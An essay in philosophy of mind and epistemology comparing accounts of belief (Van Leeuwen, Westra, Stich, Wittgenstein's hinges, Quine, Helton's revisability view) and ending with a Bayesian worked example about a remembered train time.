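Neil Van Leeuwen, a philosopher who works on the cognitive science of religion, argues that "belief" covers at least two attitudes, which he calls factual belief and religious credence. "Credence" here does not mean a degree of confidence. The two attitudes differ in how a person processes a representation, not in its content. A student who misread a history book may have the false factual belief that Mao's policies caused no famine, while a committed Maoist may hold the same claim as a religious credence.

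In Van Leeuwen's account, factual beliefs lead people to act in ways that would satisfy their desires if the beliefs were true. They also have three defining properties. The first is independence of practical setting, which means that a factual belief guides behavior in every setting where its content is relevant, including games and rituals. In an experiment by Golomb and Kuersten, adults joined children in a pretend picnic and then actually bit into the Play-Doh "cookie". The children were surprised, so they must have been keeping track of it as Play-Doh all along.

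Factual beliefs also have what Van Leeuwen calls cognitive governance, meaning they supply the background information for inferences among other attitudes. If you imagine Michelangelo's *David* falling off a boat, you will probably imagine it sinking, because you believe that it is marble and that marble sinks. Imaginings don't govern factual beliefs in this way, or you would come to believe that the statue was at the bottom of the sea. Harris and Kavanaugh found the same pattern in children who watched a teddy bear "pour" pretend milk. When asked to dry the floor, the children wiped the spot directly below, although nobody had shown them where the milk landed. Van Leeuwen thinks factual beliefs govern hypotheses and acceptances in the same way, but he knew of no experiments on this.

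The third property is vulnerability to evidence, which he defines in two steps:

1. An attitude is evidentially vulnerable if it tends to disappear, whether the person likes it or not, when it conflicts with what she perceives or when she realizes that it leads to a contradiction.
2. An attitude is also evidentially vulnerable if it tends to disappear in the same involuntary way when it contradicts, or fails to cohere with, other evidentially vulnerable states.

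Suppose you believe that your bike is in the garage and that Bryan isn't using it. When you find the garage empty, you lose the first belief. Given what else you believe, you may lose the second too, even though you haven't seen Bryan on the bike. The definition specifies that the loss is involuntary because people also revise hypotheses in response to evidence, but can choose whether to do so. Van Leeuwen's later book, *Religion as Make-Believe*, makes involuntariness a separate criterion. For example, once you see beer in the fridge, you can't help believing that it is there.

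A belief can be vulnerable to evidence without being open to argument. You lose the belief about the bike by looking, without first considering it as a claim. A vulnerable belief can also survive the loss of its only support. A plain record of 11:45 can survive news that discredits the railway employee who gave that time, because the news doesn't contradict the time itself.

Van Leeuwen holds that religious credences generally lack all these properties and have others of their own. People feel that they are acting rightly when they act on their credences, and they elaborate on them freely. They also hold credences on the word of special authorities, and can lose them when an authority is disgraced. Van Leeuwen cites a study by Sauvayre in which a conflict of values, such as discovering that the guru had behaved immorally, triggered the final stage of doubt in 71 percent of departures from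 cults.

The evidence that religious credences depend on their setting is mixed. In *The Factual Belief Fallacy*, Van Leeuwen describes a study in which Duhaime asked shopkeepers in Marrakech to choose among three ways of dividing money between themselves and charity. Everyone who chose within about 20 minutes of hearing the call to prayer picked the most charitable option, compared with half of those who chose at other times. Van Leeuwen concludes that the call switches religious credences on. But the call is also a reminder, and reminders can prompt people to act on ordinary beliefs too.

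He also cites Gilkes's account of church services in which worshippers behave as if the Holy Spirit controlled their bodies. In every service she had seen, these episodes ended before the final hymn and the recessional. Forgetfulness wouldn't explain this timing, although the worshippers might also factually believe that the Spirit comes during worship and leaves when it ends.

The main criticism of the two-attitude view is that the supposed marks of religious credence also appear in beliefs about science. Maarten Boudry and Jerry Coyne point out that many people believe their country is in a recession, or that space-time can be curved, with only a vague idea of what this means. They leave the details to experts, much as Catholics leave the Trinity to theologians. Neil Levy adds that adults who have studied mechanics in college still use naive physics to predict how things move. He concludes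 that factual beliefs, too, can guide people in some settings but not others.

Van Leeuwen answers that his critics overlook factual beliefs because these are too obvious to notice. For example, you may be unclear about what a recession is and still be clear that you haven't had a raise in four years. Against Levy, he argues that when what people learn about mechanics fails to guide them, it is sometimes a performance error caused by a contrary intuition that interferes. By contrast, an actress imagining herself as Lady Macbeth while she waits for coffee makes no error when she answers to her own name, because imagining normally guides behavior only in play or on the stage. He thinks religious credences stop guiding behavior outside sacred settings for the same kind of reason.

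This answer shows that people do have plain beliefs of the kind Van Leeuwen describes. But it doesn't settle what attitude a layperson has toward curved space-time, an attitude he counts as neither factual belief nor religious credence. In Sperber's terms, it is a reflective belief held on the word of physicists, and Sperber treats belief in the Trinity the same way. So if religious credence is a separate attitude, half-understanding and deference to authority can't be what distinguishes it. Van Leeuwen has to rely on its dependence on setting and its connection with a person's identity.

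Van Leeuwen also says that people tend to think with factual beliefs, "not about them", which is nearly the definition of a background fact. But none of his criteria for factual belief requires this. On the day you ask about the train, you think of 11:45 as something the employee told you, yet you would act on it anywhere, use it when you imagine missing the train, and drop it if you saw a different time on the departure board. So it is both a factual belief and a reasoned-about belief. Conversely, a worshipper might use a religious credence throughout a service without thinking of it as a claim.

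### When others have a stake in the belief

Westra argues in *Symbolic Belief in Social Cognition* that people use two concepts of belief when they think about one another, though he largely stays out of the dispute over whether there are two attitudes. People use the epistemic concept to keep track of what somebody takes to be true, such as that a marble is in the basket. They use the symbolic concept for beliefs that express a person's social identity. Westra gives the example of George, a QAnon follower who told a television interviewer in 2021 that Donald Trump was still president. If George had admitted that Trump wasn't running the government, other believers would probably have accused him of disloyalty, which nobody would do over a change of mind about a marble.

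Westra supports this with experiments by Heiphetz and colleagues. In one, participants completed short stories in which somebody held that aspirin was not a cure. The character's reason was either that prayer worked better or that aspirin had failed before, and participants chose "believe" over "think" much more often in the prayer version. The claim was the same in both versions, so its content can't explain the difference. In another study, children aged 5 to 10 and adults were more willing to say that both sides could be right in a disagreement about God than in one about the size of germs.

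A symbolic belief can be either a background fact or a reasoned-about belief. Someone who grew up in a church may never have considered its doctrine as a claim, while a convert may have spent years weighing it, yet fellow members could regard the doctrine as equally central to who each of them is. The concept of symbolic belief does help explain why an argument that seems good to an outsider may have no effect on a believer, who risks losing friends by giving way.

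### Information that isn't available as a premise

In his 1978 paper *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, the philosopher Stephen Stich described psychological states that help produce beliefs without being beliefs themselves. He said these states, which he called subdoxastic, differ from beliefs in two ways. People normally can't become aware of them and report them, and they are largely cut off from the inferences that connect a person's beliefs with one another.

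Stich illustrates the second difference with grammar. Suppose you believe that if a certain grammatical rule holds, Noam Chomsky is seriously mistaken. If you also come to believe the rule, you will probably infer that he is mistaken. But if the rule is only in your language-processing mechanism, you won't draw that conclusion, even though you rely on the rule whenever you talk.

The speaker uses the rule about "herself" without considering it as a claim, but the rule is not a background fact, because she can't combine it with the other things she knows. (Some philosophers doubt that speakers represent such rules at all, and would say that she simply has a skill.) If a linguist persuaded her that she had described the rule wrongly, her belief about grammar would change, but she would still understand "herself" as before.

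In *The Cognizer's Innards* (1993), the philosopher Andy Clark and the developmental psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith describe how information isolated in this way can become available to other processes. They distinguish knowledge in a system from knowledge available to it. A child or a simple neural network can succeed at a task because its procedure for that task contains information that no other process can use. Karmiloff-Smith's theory of representational redescription holds that the human mind repeatedly re-represents such information in more explicit forms. At the implicit level, only the procedure itself can use it. At the next level, E1, other parts of the mind can use it too, but the child isn't conscious of it. At E2 she is conscious of it, and at E3 she can put it into words.

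Karmiloff-Smith's earlier experiments with Bärbel Inhelder, in which children balanced blocks on a narrow support, illustrate the change. Children of about four could balance even blocks with a hidden weight at one end, because they felt which way each block was tipping and adjusted it. Six-year-olds tended to place every block at its midpoint, and when the weighted ones fell, they put them aside as impossible to balance. By about eight, children could balance both kinds. The six-year-olds had acquired something like a background fact, that things balance in the middle, and applying it to every block made them worse at the task.

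Information has to become available in this way before a person can use it as a general premise or think about it. But even at E3, a child who says that things balance in the middle may only be stating what she takes to be a fact. To reason about it as a belief, she would also have to consider why she thinks so, or whether the fallen blocks count against it.

### Looking through a representation

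Thomas Metzinger applies a similar contrast to conscious experience. In *Being No One* (2003), he calls a conscious representation transparent if the person can attend only to what it represents, and not to the processing that produces it. When you look at a tree, for example, you seem to be in direct contact with it. A representation is opaque to the extent that you can also notice it as a representation, as you usually can with a deliberate thought, or with a dream once you realize you are dreaming. Being convinced that your brain constructs what you see isn't enough to make your experience of the tree opaque.

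Someone who pictures the straight flight path probably looks through her picture similarly, until she remembers the curve of the Earth. But transparency and opacity are properties of conscious experience, whereas the train time remains a background fact for you while you sleep. Opacity also doesn't involve holding anything true. For example, a dreamer who realizes she is only dreaming that she is flying has noticed a representation and stopped believing it.

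### The five cases compared

The table below applies four tests to one item from each case. For the traveler, that item is the straight path she pictures, not her knowledge that the Earth is round.

| Case | Used freely as a premise | Recognized by the holder as a claim | Tied to one context | Open to revision by argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule for "herself" | No, only in processing language | No | Yes, using language | No |
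| Client's innocence | No, only in work on the case | Yes | Yes, the defense | Yes, but by arguments about how to conduct the case |
| The Trinity | Hardly, since little follows from it for him | Yes | Yes for Van Leeuwen; Sperber's account doesn't require it | In part, mainly by arguments about the authority behind it |
| Straight flight path | Yes, until she reflects | No, until she reflects | No | Argument corrects the conclusion, but the picture tends to return |
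| 11:45, source forgotten | Yes | No | No | Yes, once somebody raises the question, but not by news about the source alone |

Only the last two rows describe background facts, and argument affects the two differently. Van Leeuwen makes an exception in his scheme for people's untaught expectations about how physical things behave. These guide action in every setting and govern what people imagine, but evidence and education hardly change them. He suggests that natural selection has shaped them instead. He calls them intuitive beliefs, a much narrower use of the term than Sperber's, which also covers a remembered train time. The picture of the straight flight path behaves like one of these expectations, although it needn't be innate, since a lifetime of short journeys and flat maps might produce it just as well.

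The first two columns separate background facts from reasoned-about beliefs. Dennett's and Metzinger's contrasts are variants of this distinction, because both separate relying on a representation from considering the representation itself. Dennett applies this to sentences and Metzinger to experiences. Stich's contrast concerns the earlier question of whether information is available to a person's general reasoning at all, and Clark and Karmiloff-Smith describe how it becomes available.

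Acceptance, religious credence and symbolic belief are independent of the distinction. Acceptance depends on a decision, religious credence on a practical setting, and symbolic belief on what other people think of the belief. None of these determines whether someone is considering a claim or simply using it.

Recognizing something as a claim also doesn't guarantee that evidence will change it. The lawyer is well aware that her client's innocence is open to dispute. New evidence could make her surer that he is guilty, and she could still argue from the premise that he is innocent.

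## Whether what is taken for granted can be revised

The lawyer knows that her premise is in dispute, and she keeps arguing from it whatever the evidence shows. People also reason from many premises that they have never recognized as claims. Some philosophers have argued that every mind must rely on something it isn't examining. If they are right, some of what people take for granted might never be open to argument.

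### Two regress arguments

A regress argument shows that a proposal can't work because each step would require another step of the same kind, without end. One example is Sperber's point that a label reading "I believe that" can't by itself turn a claim P into a belief. Mary could have the whole labeled sentence in mind and only doubt it, wish it were true or daydream about it. In full, the argument runs:

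1. Having a sentence in mind isn't enough for believing it, even if the sentence is "I believe that P".
2. So the label makes Mary a believer only if her mind already treats the labeled sentence as true.
3. If treating a sentence as true always took a further label, she would need infinitely many labels to believe anything.
4. Mary has a finite mind, and she does believe things.
5. So her mind treats some sentences as true without labeling them.

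This proves that some records work as data simply because of how the mind uses them, but not that Mary can't also think about them. On the day you asked about the train, you could believe the time both outright and as something the employee had told you, and you could have checked his answer against a timetable. While checking, you would have relied on something else, such as your ability to read a timetable.

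Lewis Carroll, the logician who wrote the Alice books, published the other regress in 1895. In his short dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, the Tortoise picks out three statements from Euclid's geometry:

- A: Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- Z: The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

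The Tortoise accepts A and B and challenges Achilles to force him, logically, to accept Z. Achilles asks him to accept another statement, C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts C once Achilles has written it down, but points out that he might accept A, B and C and still not see that Z follows from them. So Achilles adds D, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true, and then a similar statement, E. Some months later Achilles has a thousand and one steps in his notebook, and the Tortoise tells him that there are several million more to come.

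Carroll never states a moral. Abeles and Moktefi (2017), in their introduction to *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, report that the dialogue drew no replies in his lifetime, although it is now a classic in the philosophy of logic. One common reconstruction is this:

1. The Tortoise will draw a conclusion only after he has accepted a statement that it follows from his premises.
2. Once he accepts that statement, it is one more premise, so he needs a new statement about the longer list.
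3. He therefore never gets to Z, however many statements he accepts.
4. People do draw conclusions.
5. So they sometimes go from premises to a conclusion without first accepting a statement that it follows.

Carroll's regress concerns inference, so it doesn't show that anyone has to leave a premise unexamined. Someone who infers Z from A and B relies on a way of reasoning, which is more like the English speaker's rule for "herself" than like the train time. Even if she had checked all her premises, she would still have to reason in some way she wasn't checking at that moment.

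### Taking turns on watch

Together, the two regress arguments give good reason to think that a mind always relies on something it isn't examining, but they don't show that there is some particular thing it can never examine. Similarly, a ship needs somebody on watch every night, but the sailors can take turns. In symbols, let U(x, t) mean that a person relies on x at time t without examining it. The arguments support ∀t ∃x U(x, t), which means that at every time she relies on something unexamined, but not ∃x ∀t U(x, t), which means that it is the same thing every time.

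Achilles examines the step from A and B to Z when he writes it down as C, because he can then ask whether C is true. Philosophers have examined even very basic rules this way. Modus tollens is the rule that takes you from "if it rained, the street is wet" and "the street isn't wet" to "it didn't rain". In 2012 Seth Yalcin published what he presented as a counterexample to it. Readers can decide whether he is right without relying on modus tollens, though they have to rely on some other rules of inference.

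The regresses don't prove that a person can examine everything in turn, either. Some things might have to be taken for granted in every examination, just as a ship might have only one sailor who knows how to keep watch.

Otto Neurath, a member of the Vienna Circle of philosophers and scientists, thought that nothing in science has such a position. In *Protocol Sentences*, he denied that science can start from observation reports that are certain once and for all. He compared us to sailors who have to rebuild their ship on the open sea. In an earlier version of the comparison, published in 1921, the sailors must replace each beam as soon as they remove it, using the rest of the ship as support. They can end up with an entirely new ship, but only gradually.

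Zovko and Renić (2024), in *Neurath's Ship Metaphor*, object that shipbuilders can replace planks one by one only in a dock, not at sea. Facts about real ships don't show how beliefs can be revised, but it is fair to ask whether you can always rely on the rest of your beliefs while you revise one of them, as Neurath assumed. This is easy to accept for the train time, but harder for your trust in your own memory, because you would have to remember the result of any test you ran on it.

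W. V. O. Quine, who made Neurath's ship famous, argued in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951) that no statement is immune to revision. He reasoned that an experience never conflicts with one statement alone. Suppose you wait on the platform one Sunday night and no train comes at 11:45. You could conclude that the railway has changed the time, but also that it has canceled this one train or that your watch is wrong. You can keep any one of your beliefs if you change enough of the others, and by the same reasoning you can give any one of them up. Quine applied this even to logic. He noted that people had proposed dropping the law of excluded middle, by which either a statement or its negation is true, in order to simplify quantum mechanics. (Some formal models of belief change do protect logical truths from revision.)

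Jerrold Katz, a philosopher of language, replied in *Realistic Rationalism* (1998) that Quine can't apply his claim to the principles that govern revision itself. For example, Quine needs the principle that contradictions are unacceptable, because otherwise a conflict with experience wouldn't give anyone a reason to change their beliefs. An argument against this principle would have to rely on it. But that isn't always a mistake, because if following a rule leads you to conclude that the rule is faulty, that counts against the rule. Katz's objection is more convincing against giving up all such principles at once, which would be like Neurath's sailors taking their whole ship apart at sea.

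Quine's claim is about statements in a body of theory, so we can't infer from it what a particular person can doubt. Physicists as a group might abandon a law over the course of a century even though most of those who grew up with it never managed to give it up.

### Hinges

Ludwig Wittgenstein thought that some of the things people take for granted have a special status. He explained why in notes from the last year and a half of his life, which his editors published in 1969 as *On Certainty*. He was responding to G. E. Moore, who had claimed to know for certain that he had two hands and that the Earth had existed long before his birth. Wittgenstein agreed that Moore couldn't sensibly doubt these things, but he objected to the word "know". A person who knows something can normally give a ground for it surer than the claim itself, and Moore had no ground surer than the fact that he had two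 hands. If you really doubted that you had two hands, looking wouldn't help, because you would have just as much reason to doubt your eyes.

His case for a special class of certainties runs roughly as follows:

1. To doubt a claim, a person needs some idea of how to check it.
2. Every check relies on things that she isn't doubting at the time.
3. So nobody can doubt everything at once.
4. Some certainties are involved in so many of our checks that if we doubted them, we would have no way left to check anything.

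A historian can look for documents to find out whether Napoleon won a certain battle. If she doubts that the Earth existed 200 years ago, no document can help her, because she no longer has any reason to think that a document could be that old. Wittgenstein compared such certainties to hinges, which have to stay in place for the door to turn. The claim that nobody can doubt everything at once establishes no more than the regress arguments did. Wittgenstein uses examples to support the last step, which picks out particular certainties.

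The train time isn't a hinge, because you can check it on a posted timetable, and if it turns out to be wrong, you can go on checking things as before. But we usually take hinges for granted just as silently. Wittgenstein remarks that nobody explicitly teaches us most of them, and that we can discover them afterward, like the axis around which a body turns.

He also didn't think they all stay fixed forever. He compared them to the bed and banks of a river, which are partly hard rock and partly sand that the water moves. People can test a sentence at one time and use the same sentence to test other claims at another. He treated it as certain that nobody had ever been on the moon, since the whole of physics seemed to rule it out, but the first moon landing took place the same year *On Certainty* was published.

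Philosophers who have developed these notes disagree about what attitude people have toward a hinge. Duncan Pritchard argues in *Epistemic Angst* (2015) that hinge commitments aren't beliefs, at least in the sense that matters for knowledge, because beliefs in that sense have to respond to reasons. In his view, particular hinges all express one general commitment, that we aren't radically mistaken about the world. The particular ones can change as a person's other beliefs change, but the general one stays. For example, somebody who moves from Oxford to London will soon take it for granted that she lives in London, without having weighed the evidence.

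In *Extended Rationality* (2015), Annalisa Coliva concentrates on very general hinges, such as the proposition that there are physical objects. She holds that we accept these without evidence, and that accepting them is part of what it is to form beliefs based on perception, so we couldn't give them up and continue that practice.

Danièle Moyal-Sharrock argues in *Understanding Wittgenstein's On Certainty* (2004) that hinges aren't propositions, and that our certainty consists in how we act. You show that you are certain of the floor by walking on it. Someone who says "I have two hands" after an accident is giving information, and Moyal-Sharrock treats that sentence as only a double of the hinge, with the same words but a different use. She thinks that some hinges belong to a place and time and can change, as the certainty that no one has been to the moon did, but that others are universal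 and can't.

The moon example is a problem for anyone who holds that hinges don't respond to evidence. Most people stopped taking it for granted that nobody had been there because they saw the landing on television or read about it, which is ordinary evidence. A defender can say that it was never a hinge, only a very firm belief. But if she reclassifies every certainty that evidence overturns, her claim becomes true by definition. It seems better to treat being a hinge as a role that a certainty can gain or lose, as the river comparison does. But nobody has produced a case like the moon for Coliva's general assumptions.

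### If you can't revise it, is it a belief?

Pritchard's reason for saying that hinges aren't beliefs resembles a requirement that the philosopher Grace Helton places on all beliefs. In *If You Can't Change What You Believe, You Don't Believe It* (2020), she argues that a mental state is a belief only if the person can revise it in response to strong enough evidence against it. Revising a belief can mean losing it, suspending it or holding it less firmly. The revision need not be voluntary, just as people can recognize a friend's voice without choosing to. But the person must be able to revise the belief with the psychological mechanisms and skills they already have.

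This requirement is weaker than it may sound, because people can be very reluctant to revise a belief even when they are able to. Helton cites an experiment by Schwind and colleagues in which participants chose one of eight arguments to read, four for and four against using drugs to improve healthy people's abilities. Participants tended to pick an argument they already agreed with, and their views hardly changed. When the researchers encouraged them to read one from the other side, they moderated their views, so they had been able to revise them all along.

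Helton's argument has two premises:

1. If a person believes something and has strong, undefeated evidence against it, she has a rational obligation to revise the belief.
2. If she has a rational obligation to revise a mental state, she is able to revise it with the mechanisms and skills she already has.
3. So if a person believes something and has strong, undefeated evidence against it, she is able to revise it.

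Helton supports the obligation with everyday cases. If you believe there is fruit on the kitchen table and then see an empty bowl, you ought to stop believing it. Other duties can outweigh this one. Perhaps you owe it to your daughter to believe that she didn't shoplift, even after seeing the surveillance footage, but you still have the rational obligation. Some philosophers object that we can't have obligations about beliefs because we don't choose them. Helton answers that we blame a friend who feels no remorse for hurting us, even though people probably can't feel remorse at will. We blame her because her lack of remorse shows what she cares about, and beliefs can likewise show how much someone cares about truth.

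Helton supports the link between obligation and ability by comparing two people with a false belief about what a text means. If both look at a Mandarin translation of the text, only the one who reads Mandarin could be obliged to change her mind. One could object that the other lacks the evidence, so Helton adds the case of someone partway through a long proof who has all the evidence she needs but is at the limit of what she can process. Helton thinks she isn't obliged to draw the conclusion either.

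Only mechanisms and skills limit what we ought to do, not our other mental states. A juror who dislikes the defendant ought to give up her belief in his guilt even if she can't do so while she dislikes him.

It follows that some states that look just like beliefs aren't beliefs. Helton imagines Sheryl, who learned on excellent evidence that her local farmer's market is on Fridays. A small brain lesion then leaves her unable to revise this one view. She sees flyers for the new Sunday market and even happens to visit it, but she keeps turning up on Fridays. Helton concludes that Sheryl no longer believes the market is on Fridays, and that her state must be something else, such as an assumption or a pretense.

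Most people would probably say that Sheryl believes it, since she sincerely says so, acts on it and reasons from it. Helton replies that a person can do each of these without believing. A man who deceives himself may sincerely say that his husband is faithful when deep down he believes otherwise. Someone pretending to be an elephant acts on the pretense, and a geometry student can reason from the supposition that a triangle has four sides. Helton argues that even all three together aren't enough. Her example is Carolyn, a teenager in a novel, whose uncle abuses her. Carolyn says he is a vampire, and acts and reasons as if he were. Helton reads this as a far-reaching fantasy that helps Carolyn cope with what she really believes about him.

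This reading of Carolyn is plausible because she has another belief about her uncle that explains the fantasy. Sheryl has no other belief about the market day, so in her case the conclusion depends almost entirely on the two premises.

### The premises and delusions

Delusions make good test cases because real people have them. Someone with Capgras delusion insists that an impostor has replaced a person close to her, such as her husband, even though he looks the same and everyone assures her it is him. Philosophers disagree about whether she believes it. Helton lists Currie and Ravenscroft among those who say delusions aren't beliefs, and Bayne and Pacherie among those who think they are, at least in part.

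People call the woman's delusion irrational, but that may not show that the premise about obligation fits her case. They wouldn't call her irrational for only imagining that her husband was an impostor, so the criticism is what we would expect if she believes it and ought to stop. However, in an earlier version of her paper, *The Revisability View of Belief*, Helton remarks that something can be rationally better without anyone being obliged to do it. People might mean only that the woman would be thinking better without the delusion.

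The premise about ability is harder to defend. Suppose illness has destroyed whatever mechanism she would need to weigh the evidence about her husband. Helton's principle then implies that she has no obligation to revise her view, and since believers do have that obligation, she doesn't believe that he is an impostor. A critic can reply that she plainly does believe it, because she locks her husband out and worries about where the real one has gone, so one of the premises must be false.

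Helton's own account of rational norms partly supports the critic. She says that a norm is "a measuring tape, not a whip", because we use it to assess thinking even if it never guides anyone. A norm like that can apply to someone who is unable to meet it. Helton could answer that we use this norm to measure how much somebody cares about truth, and that we can't learn anything about that from a destroyed mechanism. This is a good reason not to blame the woman, but a weaker reason to deny that she has the belief.

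It is also unclear whether people with delusions lack the ability to revise them. Helton points out in the earlier version that something can hide an ability without removing it, just as padding keeps a glass from breaking even though the glass is still fragile. Strong emotion can hide our ability to revise a belief in this way. The philosopher Carolina Flores draws on a wide range of clinical findings in *Delusional Evidence-Responsiveness* (2021) to argue that people with delusions have the capacity to respond to evidence against their delusions, but that other factors mask it. If she is right, Helton can count most delusions as beliefs, and only cases like Sheryl's remain in dispute.

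### Bishop's and Van Leeuwen's objections

Helton presented *The Revisability View of Belief* at an online conference in 2015, where Van Leeuwen and the philosopher Michael Bishop commented on it. Bishop imagined two people with the same brain lesion, only one of whom ever comes across evidence that the market has moved. Helton's wording at the time implied that the one who never saw the evidence might believe the market was on Fridays while the other didn't, even if they were physically identical until the evidence appeared. Helton accepted the objection and changed her definition to depend on whether a person would revise her view if she had the evidence. Neither of the two would, so neither has a belief.

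Bishop also pointed out that someone might be able to revise each of 18 views separately but not the single long claim that combines them. Helton was willing to say that this person doesn't believe the long claim. Bishop then asked about a gambler who bets on two claims she believes and on a third that she sees follows from them. The third claim is slightly too complex for her to revise. Her sister, who is a little quicker, makes the same bets and could revise all three claims. It seems odd to explain the sisters' third bets differently. Helton replied that both sisters accept the third claim, though only the quicker one believes it, and that acceptance explains the bets.

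This reply is a bigger concession than the others. As Helton acknowledged, it commits her to saying that beliefs guide action only because they are a kind of acceptance, not because they are beliefs. Bishop suggested, half in jest, that she might have found an argument for doing without beliefs altogether. Helton answered that we still need them to explain why some acceptances change in response to evidence. Even so, we can predict what a person will do with a claim she takes for granted without knowing whether it is a belief in Helton's sense, since Sheryl, for example, plans her Fridays around the market in either case.

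Bishop's remaining worry was about where ability ends. A sportswriter might need 20 seconds to discover that a mathematical claim she accepts is false, or three hours, or a decade of doing nothing else. If ability stops at the limit of what is humanly possible, she could believe the claim at 33 but not at 34, just because she no longer has enough of her life left to check it. Helton accepted that there may be no fact of the matter in some of these cases.

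Van Leeuwen agreed with much of Helton's conclusion but not with her way of reaching it. He described a dog called Ireland whose owners think she ought to come when they call. If she ought to come, then she can, but the owners should not conclude from this that she can hear them. They should test her hearing first and then decide whether the rule makes sense. Likewise, he argued, psychologists should find out which mental states respond to evidence before philosophers decide what norms apply to them.

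Helton replied that her argument gives a strong but not decisive reason. She would give up her account of belief if people could revise few or none of their views, but she cites experiments like the one by Schwind and colleagues to show that they can revise many. In the 2020 paper, she uses the same test to reject a parallel argument, which begins from the claim that people ought to form beliefs only on good evidence. If people automatically believe whatever they understand, as Bendaña and Mandelbaum think, that argument would imply that they have almost no beliefs, so Helton concludes that there is no such norm.

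The reply answers Van Leeuwen about belief in general, but it doesn't help with any particular state. To find out whether Sheryl can revise her view about the market, we have to show her the flyers and see what happens. We can then use Helton's argument to decide whether to call her view a belief.

### Routes of change

A claim that someone takes for granted can change in at least three ways. She can reason about it, which requires her to recognize it as a claim. New experience or habit can change it without her ever considering it, as when she sees the empty fruit bowl or gets used to a new address after moving. Outside interference can also change it. In Helton's examples, a bolt of lightning wipes out your belief that today is Wednesday, and a newspaper report that the government has captured an extraterrestrial makes you fall off your chair and hit your head, which destroys your belief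 that there are no extraterrestrials. The report is good evidence against that belief, but the belief changed because of the blow.

It is sometimes hard to tell whether reasoning produced a change. Schwitzgebel asked Helton about unconscious prejudices, which training can sometimes reduce. She said that they would count as beliefs if people could revise them rationally, however slowly, but not if the training worked only by association, as when a dog learns to expect food at the sound of a bell. Another participant objected that a sufficiently complex system of associations could itself carry out rational thinking. Loss of religious faith raises a similar difficulty. Someone whose faith no argument had affected for years may lose it after her child dies. Grief may have changed her without argument, or she may have found an argument she already knew convincing for the first time.

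The authors discussed here mean different things by saying that something can change:

| Author | What can or can't change | The kind of change in question |
|---|---|---|
| Quine | Any statement in a body of theory | Reasoned adjustment after a conflict with experience |
| Wittgenstein | Certainties that people share | Mainly persuasion, upbringing and events, when no shared grounds remain |
| Pritchard | A person's particular hinges | Indirect change, as her other beliefs change |
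| Coliva | General assumptions behind perception | None that leaves the practice of forming beliefs intact |
| Moyal-Sharrock | Ways of acting | Historical change, for local hinges only |
| Helton | One person's mental state | Any response to evidence, voluntary or not, but no outside interference |
| Van Leeuwen | One person's factual belief | Involuntary response to evidence |

Much of the apparent disagreement disappears once these differences are clear. Quine can be right that people could give up any statement if they changed enough of their other beliefs, even if Wittgenstein is also right that nobody can doubt everything at once and that some doubts make no sense in ordinary circumstances. Both allow that what is certain today may not be certain later. The philosopher Isaac Levi argued that an individual can also be certain of something now and later have good reason to give it up.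 Helton and Van Leeuwen differ mainly over whether revision has to be involuntary, which affects what they call a belief more than what they expect people to do.

Whether a belief counts as revisable can depend on which other beliefs we hold fixed, as an example from a participant in the 2015 discussion shows. Suppose you think that swans are white by definition and that Australia has no native swans. Photographs of black Australian birds won't change your mind about Australia, because you won't count the birds as swans. Helton replied that your definition keeps the photographs from being available to you as evidence, so to test whether you can revise your view, we should imagine you without the definition. The participant noted that this makes Helton's test easier to pass, since even a very committed believer would probably change her mind if enough of her other beliefs were different.

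The same holds for the train time whose source you have forgotten. You can't use news about the employee as evidence against it, but you could use a current timetable, so on Helton's view you can still revise it. A claim can therefore be revisable in her sense even if the argument someone gives you has no effect on it.

Philosophers disagree about whether the most general assumptions, such as that your memory is mostly reliable, can be revised. Coliva thinks that nobody could give these up and still form beliefs in the usual way, while Quine thinks any belief can be revised. People sometimes revise part of such an assumption in response to evidence. A woman with early dementia may be persuaded by test results that she can no longer trust her memory for recent events, and start writing everything down. But she still relies on remembering how to read her notes and where she keeps them.

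## Probability models: what is given and what is uncertain

The woman with dementia loses some, but not all, of her trust in her memory. Bayesian models describe changes like this by representing a person's opinions as numerical credences, with a rule for adjusting them when she learns something. A modeler usually represents a claim that she takes for granted by giving it probability 1.

### Conditionalization

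The standard rule is conditionalization. When you learn that E is true, your new credence in any claim T should equal your old credence in T on the supposition that E:

P_new(T) = P(T | E) = P(T and E) / P(E)

The vertical line means "given". The formula works only if P(E) is above 0, since nobody can divide by 0.

A claim that starts with probability 1 keeps it. Suppose P(K) = 1, and you learn some E:

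1. Since K has probability 1, not-K has probability 0.
2. "Not-K and E" can't be more probable than not-K, so it has probability 0 too.
3. P(not-K | E) is therefore 0 divided by P(E), which is 0.
4. So P(K | E) = 1.

The same reasoning applies to every later piece of evidence. If you learned not-K itself, you couldn't apply the rule, because you would have to divide by 0. Conditionalization also creates new claims of this kind, because once you learn E, your credence in E is 1 and stays there.

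On this model, a background fact is a claim that the agent conditions on, and a reasoned-about belief is one to which the agent assigns a credence between 0 and 1. The fit isn't perfect, because mathematicians can give Fermat's last theorem probability 1 and still hold it as a reasoned-about belief. The model represents how taking a claim for granted affects a person's other opinions, but not whether she recognizes it as a claim.

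### The employee and the online listing

Let T be the claim that the last Sunday train leaves at 11:45, and K the claim that the railway employee read the time from the current timetable. If he did, you are nearly sure of the time, so P(T | K) = 0.99. If he used an old timetable, the time may well have changed, so P(T | not-K) = 0.3.

You then check an online listing, which shows no 11:45 train. Call this evidence E. The listing occasionally leaves out a real train, so P(E | T) = 0.05. If there is no 11:45 train, the listing probably won't show one, so P(E | not-T) = 0.9. These two probabilities don't depend on what the employee was reading.

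Suppose first that you take K for granted. Your credence in T starts at 0.99, and the calculation is:

- P(E) = 0.99 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.0495 + 0.009 = 0.0585
- P(T | E) = 0.0495 / 0.0585 ≈ 0.85

Now suppose that your credence in K is only 0.9:

- P(T) = 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.891 + 0.03 = 0.921
- P(E) = 0.921 × 0.05 + 0.079 × 0.9 = 0.04605 + 0.0711 = 0.11715
- P(T | E) = 0.04605 / 0.11715 ≈ 0.39
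- P(K | E) = 0.9 × 0.0585 / 0.11715 ≈ 0.45

So T falls from about 0.92 to 0.39, and K falls from 0.9 to 0.45. The reason is easier to see if we list the four possibilities separately:

| Possibility | Before the listing | After the listing |
|---|---|---|
| Current timetable, train at 11:45 | 0.891 | 0.38 |
| Current timetable, no such train | 0.009 | 0.07 |
| Old timetable, train at 11:45 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
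| Old timetable, no such train | 0.07 | 0.54 |

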